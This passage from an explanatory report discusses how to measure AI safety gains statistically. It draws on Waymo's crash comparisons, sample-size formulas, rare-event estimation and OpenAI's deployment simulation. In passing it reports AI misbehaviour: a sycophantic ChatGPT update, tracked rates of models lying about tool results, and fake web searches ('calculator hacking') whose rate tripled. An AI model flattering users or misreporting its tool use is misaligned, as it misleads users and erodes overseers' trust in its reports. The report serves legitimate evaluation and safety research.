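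The ratings also came too early to reflect longer-term effects. In its first explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy a week of flattery and, months later, regret a decision it encouraged.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A developer that tests a filter in one trial and a new system prompt in another therefore can't just add the two gains. It has to test the combination it will release. It also has to measure the unwanted behaviour directly, as OpenAI did later in 2025 when it measured sycophancy in live trials of GPT-5.

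### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has some of the most detailed safety evidence from a comparison without random assignment. Nobody has randomly assigned journeys to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers have to find human driving that resembles Waymo's.

*Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) is Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 127 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by September 2025 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that the US road-safety regulator requires, and compared them with police records and mileage for human drivers in the same counties.

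#### Counting exposure

A count of crashes means little without the distance driven, just as a count of harmful responses means little without the number of turns. The rates being compared also need to use the same unit. Waymo's safety website gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. Across the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 vehicles in crashes and 1.9 crashes per million miles, so using the crash rate would have made Waymo look much worse.

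#### Matching the roads and the hours

The study compares driving on surface streets and excludes freeways, where human drivers have fewer crashes per mile. The researchers also matched place, day of the week and time of day, using traffic data from the company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. According to *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), Waymo's post about the research, Waymo's fleet does proportionally four times more of its driving overnight than the average human.

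| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with matched human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| An airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Human drivers in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times those of human drivers overall. Without adjusting for this, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%. The adjustment favours Waymo, but it is reasonable because driving in busy districts at 2 a.m. is more dangerous than carrying a commuter at noon.

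The intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that the researchers matched the wrong things or that human driving changed between 2023, the year of the human data, and 2025.

#### Crashes that nobody reports

Waymo's cars detect even slight contact, which the company must report, while human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises the human crash rate using a government estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Over 271 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports on its website 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an adjusted human rate of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. These figures match location but not time of day, and have not themselves been peer reviewed.

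Waymo acknowledges that unreported crashes may be more common in some cities than in others, and that it cannot easily put a margin of error on the 32% figure it uses to adjust for them. It does not adjust the count of airbag deployments, yet the reduction in those is also 82%. This suggests that under-reporting explains little of the gap.

#### What independent researchers found

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) object that the usual correction for under-reporting assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor incidents that robotaxi companies report. They instead read descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer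 police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

This figure doesn't contradict the 82%, because it covers crashes without injuries and driving only up to the end of 2024, and Teoh and colleagues did not match the time of day. The judgments were subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one. The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes.

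Rear-end crashes help to test the comparison itself. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The driver behind has most of the control over whether a car is hit from behind. The 40% reduction may have come from Waymo's cars braking more predictably, or from remaining differences in roads, hours and reporting. Even if those differences account for all of it and affect every type of crash equally, Waymo's overall reduction would still be 47% (1 − 0.32/0.60).

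*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If a type of crash falls by more than crashes in general, its share of the total should shrink. The shares of intersection and single-vehicle crashes fit the large reductions that Waymo's researchers had found. This method can include companies that keep their mileage secret, but it can't show whether their cars crash less often overall.

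#### Safer than which drivers?

In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), the editor Zachary Shahan objects that the study compares Waymo's fairly new cars with human-driven cars of every age, many without modern driver assistance. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. This matters because 189 of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

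Waymo replies on its website that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and points out that nobody has reliable local mileage for sober drivers or human taxis. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a passenger can't learn from it whether a Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car.

These doubts would matter far more if the effect were smaller. To cancel an 82% reduction, the mismatch between the groups would have to make human driving look more than five times as dangerous as it is. To cancel a 25% reduction like the one claimed for the harassment filter, a mismatch would only have to inflate the comparison group's rate by a factor of 1.33, and Waymo's adjustments for place and time alone were larger than that. An AI developer that claims a modest gain without random assignment therefore needs to match its groups much more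 closely than Waymo did.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would not show what Waymo's rides replaced. A ride removes a large risk if the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, but it may add a small one if the passenger would have taken the train. An AI safeguard raises a similar problem, because people it blocks may get what they want elsewhere.

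People blocked by the safeguard may move to another of the developer's products, such as its coding tool or the interface for outside companies, to a competitor's chatbot, or to a model they can run on their own computer. In every case, the measured rate of misuse in the protected product falls. How much harm the safeguard prevents depends on how many people give up and how much help the others find elsewhere.

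Displacement also distorts a comparison if people move into the untreated group. In the earlier example, harmful responses per 100,000 turns fell from 30 to 15 in the group with the filter and from 30 to 24 in the group without it. If both groups have the same amount of traffic and blocked users account for 3 of the 24, the unfiltered rate would otherwise have been 21. The filter therefore reduced the rate in its own group by 6, but 3 of those harmful responses reappeared in the other group. The net reduction was 3 per 100,000 turns, although simply comparing the two groups gives 9.

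The developer can deal with this by following each assigned user across all its products and comparing the total number of harmful responses, but it usually can't follow users to a competitor. It may be able to ask social networks whether they receive fewer harassment complaints, though many other things affect that number. Without such evidence, it should claim only that its own products gave fewer harmful responses, not that harassment fell.

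A safeguard can reduce harm even if some misuse moves to other tools. If those tools are slower, more expensive or less capable, some people will lose interest and others will do less damage. The developer should still try to find out how much misuse has moved, especially when a free and equally capable alternative is easy to find.

### A different mix of users

The rate can also change because different people are using the product. Suppose high-risk users account for 10% of turns and get 210 harmful responses per 100,000 turns, while everyone else gets 10. The overall rate is 30 (21 plus 9). If an advertising campaign attracts many ordinary users and the high-risk share drops to 5%, the overall rate falls to 20, although the model responds to both groups as before.

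A successful safeguard can raise the overall rate of the failures it is meant to prevent. If a chatbot becomes better at helping people in distress, more of them may use it. The failure rate in their conversations might halve from 400 to 200 per 100,000 turns while those conversations grow from 5% to 12% of traffic. Across all traffic, these failures would then rise from 20 to 24 per 100,000 turns, even though each distressed user is safer.

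The developer can separate the two effects by calculating a rate for each group and combining the rates in the same proportions before and after the launch. The developer must define the groups using information from before the launch, such as users' earlier activity. If the developer defines high-risk users by how often the filter blocks them, the filter determines who is in the group, and the adjusted rate may hide the filter's effect. Regenerating responses to the same past conversations also holds the mix constant, but it cannot show how real users react to the new answers.

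## How much data the claim needs

A fair comparison can still mislead if it contains too few harmful responses. Suppose a safeguard really halves the rate of a harmful behaviour, from 20 to 10 per 100,000 turns. The developer grades 100,000 turns without the safeguard and 100,000 with it. On average it will find 20 harmful responses in the first group and 10 in the second, but it could easily find 15 and 14, or 26 and 7, by chance.

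This uncertainty can be described with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval is about 12 to 31 for a count of 20, and about 5 to 18 for a count of 10. The developer's claim is about the difference, which has its own interval, from 1 more to 21 fewer harmful responses per 100,000 turns. Because that interval includes zero, the developer cannot rule out that the safeguard does nothing, even if the samples match the true rates exactly.

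A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Here it is about 45%, so the developer would miss a real halving more often than not. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

### Sample size for a given gain

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates without and with the safeguard, and *n* the number of turns in each group. For a rare behaviour, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about √((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*). An interval excludes zero when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

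*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To detect a fall from 20 to 10 harmful responses per 100,000 turns, the developer needs 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 turns in each group. The developer would then expect about 47 harmful responses without the safeguard and 24 with it.

| Fall in the rate per 100,000 turns | Turns needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 200 to 100 | 24,000 |
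| 20 to 10 | 235,000 |
| 2 to 1 | 2.4 million |
| 20 to 15 | 1.1 million |
| 20 to 18 | 7.4 million |

The number of turns needed rises in proportion to the behaviour's rarity, and it rises faster as the gain shrinks. Detecting a 10% reduction takes about 32 times as much data as detecting a 50% one. A grader's false alarms also increase the data needed, because they raise both measured rates without widening the gap between them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculator for this kind of problem.

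By the formula, detecting the harassment filter's expected reduction from 60 to 45 harmful responses per 100,000 turns would take about 366,000 turns in each group, but that is only enough to show that the filter has some effect. If the developer finds the expected 220 and 165 harmful responses, the interval for the reduction runs from 8% to 39%, which is too wide to support the claim of at least 25%. If the true reduction is exactly 25%, the developer will almost never be able to prove that claim, however much data it collects, because about half of all samples will show a smaller reduction. A developer should therefore claim a smaller reduction than it expects to find. For example, if the filter actually halves the rate, about 240,000 turns in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out every reduction below 25%.

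Readers also need to check what an error bar represents. Williams and colleagues draw error bars that extend one standard error on either side of the measured rate, which would capture the true rate only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide.

### Several turns from the same user

The formula assumes that each turn is independent of the others. Turns from the same user are not, because someone who asks for help with harassment once is likely to ask again. If a sample contains *m* turns from each user, the developer has to multiply the sample size by

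1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the within-user correlation. It is 0 if a user's turns resemble one another no more than they resemble a stranger's, and 1 if all of a user's turns have the same outcome. With five turns per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, and the requirement rises from 235,000 turns to about 329,000.

With 100 turns per user, the multiplier is 10.9. At this correlation, one user's turns never provide more information than ten independent turns, however many the developer grades. Grading one turn from each of many users is therefore better than grading many turns from a few.

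Ignoring the correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide, enough to make many apparent gains inconclusive.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The developer draws users at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference using all the turns of each user drawn. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument* similarly resamples each test question together with all its paraphrases. If the developer randomised by country instead of by user, it has to resample countries, and a trial in six countries may contain very little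 information even with millions of turns.

Another kind of correlation helps the developer. If the old and new systems answer the same recorded conversations, many of their failures will be on the same difficult ones, and those shared failures cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the old system fails 20 times per 100,000 conversations and the new one 10 times, with 8 failures in common. Only the conversations where the systems differ add noise, so the sum in the formula drops from 30 to 14. About 110,000 conversations, each answered by both systems, would be enough. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for tests in general.

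### Checking the results early

A developer who checks a live dashboard every day and stops the trial as soon as the result is significant is more likely to report a false gain, because each check is another chance for a false positive. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if a treatment does nothing, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level rises from 5% with one test to 14% with five tests at equal intervals as the data accumulate, and 19% with ten. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the size of a real gain, because the developer is most likely to stop when chance has inflated the estimate.

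The simplest solution is to fix the end date and analyse the results once. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, looking at the outcomes only after the measurement window had closed. If the developer has good reason to look earlier, it can require stronger evidence at each check. With five planned checks, requiring a *p*-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. (A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the safeguard does nothing.) The developer has to choose the number of checks and the threshold before the trial starts. Testing many categories of harm at once also raises the risk of a false positive.

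These rules restrict when a developer may claim a gain, but they do not require it to continue a trial that is hurting people. If harmful responses rise sharply in the group with the new system, the developer should stop the trial, even if the evidence would be too weak to publish.

### When no failures appear

Sometimes a developer examines a large sample and finds no failures at all. The true rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*). This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

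*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, according to the statistical rule of three. A product with ten million such conversations a day could then have 300 failures daily.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of a million has about a 10% chance. The developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million, or about 47 million if one failure appeared. To show that a safeguard had halved the rate, the developer would need about 470 million conversations with the safeguard and as many without it.

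Car makers encountered this problem earlier. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report gives the time each test would take with 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour:

| What the test has to show about deaths | Miles | Time |
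|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The first row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The third row is optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known exactly. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars, and would also need methods such as simulation and pilot studies. Less serious outcomes take far fewer miles to study. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the three distances fall to 3.9 million, 125 million and 161 million miles. Waymo's 271 million miles by June 2026 are therefore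 far more informative about injuries than about deaths.

Thirty million conversations may be only a small part of one day's traffic for the largest AI products, which receive billions of messages a day. After release, the main obstacles are the cost of grading the conversations and the grader's errors, which obscure a rate of one in 10 million unless people check every flag. Before release, the developer must also pay to generate the responses.

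### Small test sets

The usual error bars are least reliable for small tests because they depend on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but that the error bars are usually much too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred.

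Suppose a model fails on 2 of 50 prompts. The standard formula gives a failure rate of 4%, plus or minus 5.4 percentage points, so the interval includes negative rates. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an interval from 0.5% to 13.7%. If the model fails on none of the 50, the standard formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%.

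Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives, including Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a starting assumption about the rate. Williams and colleagues use a simple Bayesian adjustment when they compare rates as ratios. They add half a case to the count and one to the sample size, so that a category with no cases never has a rate of exactly zero.

Confidence intervals based on the bell curve are unreliable when there are few failures, even in a large sample, such as 100,000 turns with only four failures. Kalra and Paddock use the bell curve only when they expect more than 30 failures, and recommend an exact interval otherwise. A developer should therefore report the number of failures as well as the number of turns.

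### Showing that a side effect is small

The claim about the harassment filter also included a promise that refusals of harmless requests would rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Developers often support such a promise by reporting "no significant difference", but this is weak evidence because a small enough study will miss almost any real difference.

The proper method is to set a margin in advance, calculate the interval for the side effect and require the whole interval to lie below the margin. Here are two possible results for the filter:

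| Harmless requests in each group | Refused without and with the filter | 95% interval for the rise, in percentage points | Significant rise? | Below the 0.1 margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00% and 1.20% | −0.09 to 0.49 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00% and 1.03% | 0.002 to 0.058 | Yes | Yes |

In the smaller study, the rise in refusals is not statistically significant, but it could be almost five times the permitted amount. In the larger study, the rise is statistically significant but small enough to accept. If the filter has no effect on refusals and the normal refusal rate is 1%, the developer needs about 155,000 harmless requests in each group for an 80% chance of passing the test.

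The margin should depend on how many extra refusals users ought to tolerate in return for the safety gain. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always pick one that the results meet. At a normal refusal rate of 1%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows 10% more refusals, and a reviewer might reasonably demand a smaller margin.

A developer who wants to remove an old safeguard has to show that harmful responses would rise by less than an agreed amount. Finding no statistically significant rise is not enough. Kalra and Paddock suggest this kind of test for self-driving cars, if the public would accept cars slightly less safe than human drivers. It could require fewer miles of driving than proving the cars safer than human drivers, provided that they are in fact safer.

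*A Calibrated Instrument* fixes its margins in advance and also checks its measuring procedure. Its "null test" compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must come from chance or a fault in the method. A developer can run this test by repeatedly splitting the users without the filter into two random groups and comparing them. If far more than 5% of these comparisons show a significant difference, the intervals are too narrow.

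### Sampling where failures are likely

A developer can get more from a limited grading budget by oversampling risky conversations and then giving them less weight in the estimate, as Pinterest does with its images. How well this works depends on how accurate the risk score is. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and a classifier puts 1% of turns in a high-risk group that contains 80% of the failures. If the developer grades 50,000 turns from that group and 50,000 from the rest, it will find about 400 failures in the first and one in the second.

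The 400 failures give a precise estimate for the high-risk group. But each failure in the other group adds about 2 per 100,000 to the overall rate, so finding none or two instead of one changes the estimate by a fifth. The 100,000 sampled turns are therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 240,000. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the 400 failures might suggest.

Researchers have applied the same idea, known as importance sampling, to failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They alter the inputs or the model to make failures common, then weight each failure to correct for the change in its probability.

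*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether this can work for extremely small probabilities. Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models and eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of random Python code. The "failure" was an arbitrary token (a word or part of a word) that the model produced next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of input, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would almost never have found the token in that many runs.

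Two methods used importance sampling, choosing inputs that made the model more likely to produce the token. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so they did not need to find an input that produced the token. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the better extrapolation method. The simpler extrapolation method barely improved on guessing the same probability for every token. Extrapolation could still be valuable if failures exist but nobody can find an input that triggers one, because importance sampling would then tend to estimate the probability as zero. The experiment is far from supporting a safety claim, because harmful answers are much longer than one token and real users do not type random code.

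Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested models under conditions closer to real use. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, and had another model judge the answers. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The number of attempts could also change which of two models looked safer. A developer who compares two systems using one answer per prompt may therefore miss a difference or conclude that the less safe system is safer.

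To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a pattern to its internal activity to make refusal less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted them to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling of the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that level, the agreement is only a rough check, because 10,000 brute-force samples would contain about one harmful answer.

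For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but the most dangerous of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate among users, who will phrase the request in many ways. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but most outside reviewers cannot.

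Importance sampling can fail without any obvious sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes under-coverage, where the unsafe version of a model seldom produces some of the original's failures. In an invented example, the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a million. A sample of 500 will contain about 50 answers of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second, so the estimate will be about 5 in 100,000, half the true total. If one answer of the second kind did appear, its large weight would push the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high.

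This could make a safety measure look much better than it is. If the measure eliminates the first kind of answer and has no effect on the second, the estimate will probably fall to zero even though half the harm remains. A developer should repeat the estimate with several models, each altered differently, and check it against ordinary sampling where failures are common enough.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to become harmful. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling. The method depends on a signal of which partial answers are likely to become harmful, so failures that look harmless at first may remain hard to find.

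### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer may want to know how bad the worst case will be among far more prompts than it can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from the most dangerous prompts in a smaller set. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model will produce a given harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. They then put the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale and fit a straight line that shows how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a larger set.

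"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests its method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all tested combinations of sample size and model, the figure was 72%. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts.

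An error of up to a factor of ten may be acceptable when predicting whether a failure will happen at all, but it is far too large to show that a safeguard halved the risk. The researchers also used their forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous prompt on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could use such forecasts to support a claim of an enormous reduction in risk, but they would give little support to a claim of a 25% or 50% reduction.

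### New kinds of harm

All these methods require someone to define the failure in advance, as a token, a sentence or a set of instructions for a judge. They also assume test prompts resemble the ones users will send, although attackers and ordinary users change what they ask for. Jones and colleagues draw both sets of prompts from the same source and do not study what happens when the two sets differ.

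New abilities make the problem worse. If a developer gives its assistant the power to make payments, old conversations will contain few requests that could lead to a fraudulent payment, because the assistant could not have carried them out. Oversampling the riskiest old conversations will not help. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling and reweighting for rare failures in their own simulations, but warn that this would not be enough for harms that old conversations do not adequately elicit. A developer whose safeguard covers a new ability has to write new test cases or first release the ability to a small group, whose conversations will usually be too few to provide much evidence about rare failures.

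## Predicting the gain before release and checking it afterwards

A developer can make its case much stronger by predicting the result before release. Suppose it tracks the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and each rate has a 10% chance of falling by at least a quarter between releases for reasons unrelated to safety work. If the rates move independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them falls that far. A developer that writes its account afterwards can pick that one and attribute the fall to its safeguard. If it had to name one behaviour in advance, it would have only a 10% chance of being right by luck.

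A forecast also tests whether the developer understands its own safeguard. If a harassment filter works the way the developer describes, the developer should be able to estimate how much harassment it will prevent. But the forecast must be one that could easily have been wrong. If the harassment rate has stayed between 55 and 65 per 100,000 turns for a year, a developer deserves little credit for predicting "about 60".

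### The five steps of deployment simulation

OpenAI makes such forecasts with a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages from past conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with a released model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
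3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each category and estimate how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

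The researchers tried this on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, and most of the other nine concern deceptive behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 only supplied conversations for the first simulation, so the researchers made 60 forecasts, one per category for each of the other three releases. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts long after those models came out, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test of prediction.

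They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses scores on Challenging Prompts, the deliberately hard test described earlier, and covers only nine categories.

### Predicting the direction of change

Nine categories and three releases give 27 cases in which both the simulation and the Challenging Prompts could predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The simulation was right in 20 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

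Three of the test's six misses in that group were for extremism. Every model scored perfectly on it, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the test predicted a direction, it was right in seven and the simulation was right in nine.

In the other 14 cases, where the real rate changed less, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in eight and the test in nine, which is little better than tossing a coin. The harassment filter's claimed fall from 60 to 45 per 100,000 belongs in this group because it is a change by a factor of only 1.33, so a correct forecast of its direction would be weak evidence.

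Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot. It knows only which changes the simulation predicts. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and had the direction right in ten of them. Six of the 12 predictions were falls, which a developer would have presented as safety gains:

| New model and behaviour | Change in simulation | Change in production |
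|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | −45% | −44% |
| GPT-5.2, self-harm | −82% | −9% |
| GPT-5.2, violent wrongdoing | −58% | +26% |
| GPT-5.2, graphic violence | −44% | +1% |
| GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing | −39% | −36% |
| GPT-5.4, non-violent wrongdoing | −39% | −14% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and four greatly overstated the gain users got. Some of the gap is due to chance. The simulated self-harm rate for GPT-5.2 was 1.3 per 100,000, or about two responses if the simulation used around 200,000 conversations. The production figures also reflect changes in what users asked for, so GPT-5.2 may have handled violent requests better than GPT-5.1 even though harmful answers became more common. Still, a developer that had published these six gains from the simulation alone would have been badly wrong about most of them.

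### Predicting the rate

Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. Any forecast that rates fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

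Williams and colleagues had preregistered a comparison with that simple forecast for GPT-5.4, meaning that they filed their predictions and analysis plan before seeing the results. If a method predicts a rate *p* and the sample has *K* cases among *N* turns, its score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A lower score is better, and a method scores especially badly if it predicts that a behaviour will be very rare but the behaviour turns out to be common. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

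To allow for chance, the researchers took the difference in score for each category and reversed the signs in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the real average did (*p* = 0.66). So the study does not support the claim that the simulation beats assuming no change.

Six of the 20 categories show how varied the results were, in cases per 100,000 turns:

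| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, since nobody could have predicted a threefold rise from the previous rate. But the forecast for fabricated facts worsened the average by more than that success improved it. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, but a researcher who drops the worst category after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

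The worst error was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches mentioned earlier. The simulation predicted an 85% fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had been trying to fix this behaviour, the simulated result would have looked like a successful fix. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

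They also point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a category is in the first group only if the no-change forecast was wrong about it. The result still suggests that simulation is more useful for spotting large changes than for measuring small ones.

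The simulation scored better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The Challenging Prompts were a weak baseline, because the researchers converted test scores to rates by fitting a line to three points per category, one for each earlier model. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast from the line was 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

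### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product or because people's conversations change. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by having it answer openings from its own production conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's:

forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate).

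Both rates in the first ratio come from the simulation, so only the conversations differ. In the second ratio, the conversations come from the same period, so any gap beyond chance comes from the environment. The two errors can cancel, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate responses and the software in the live product, which they have since fixed.

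That is mildly encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment but can't know next month's conversations. The researchers think sampling only the most recent conversations would reduce the second kind of error. They had sampled from long periods, hoping to even out seasonal changes.

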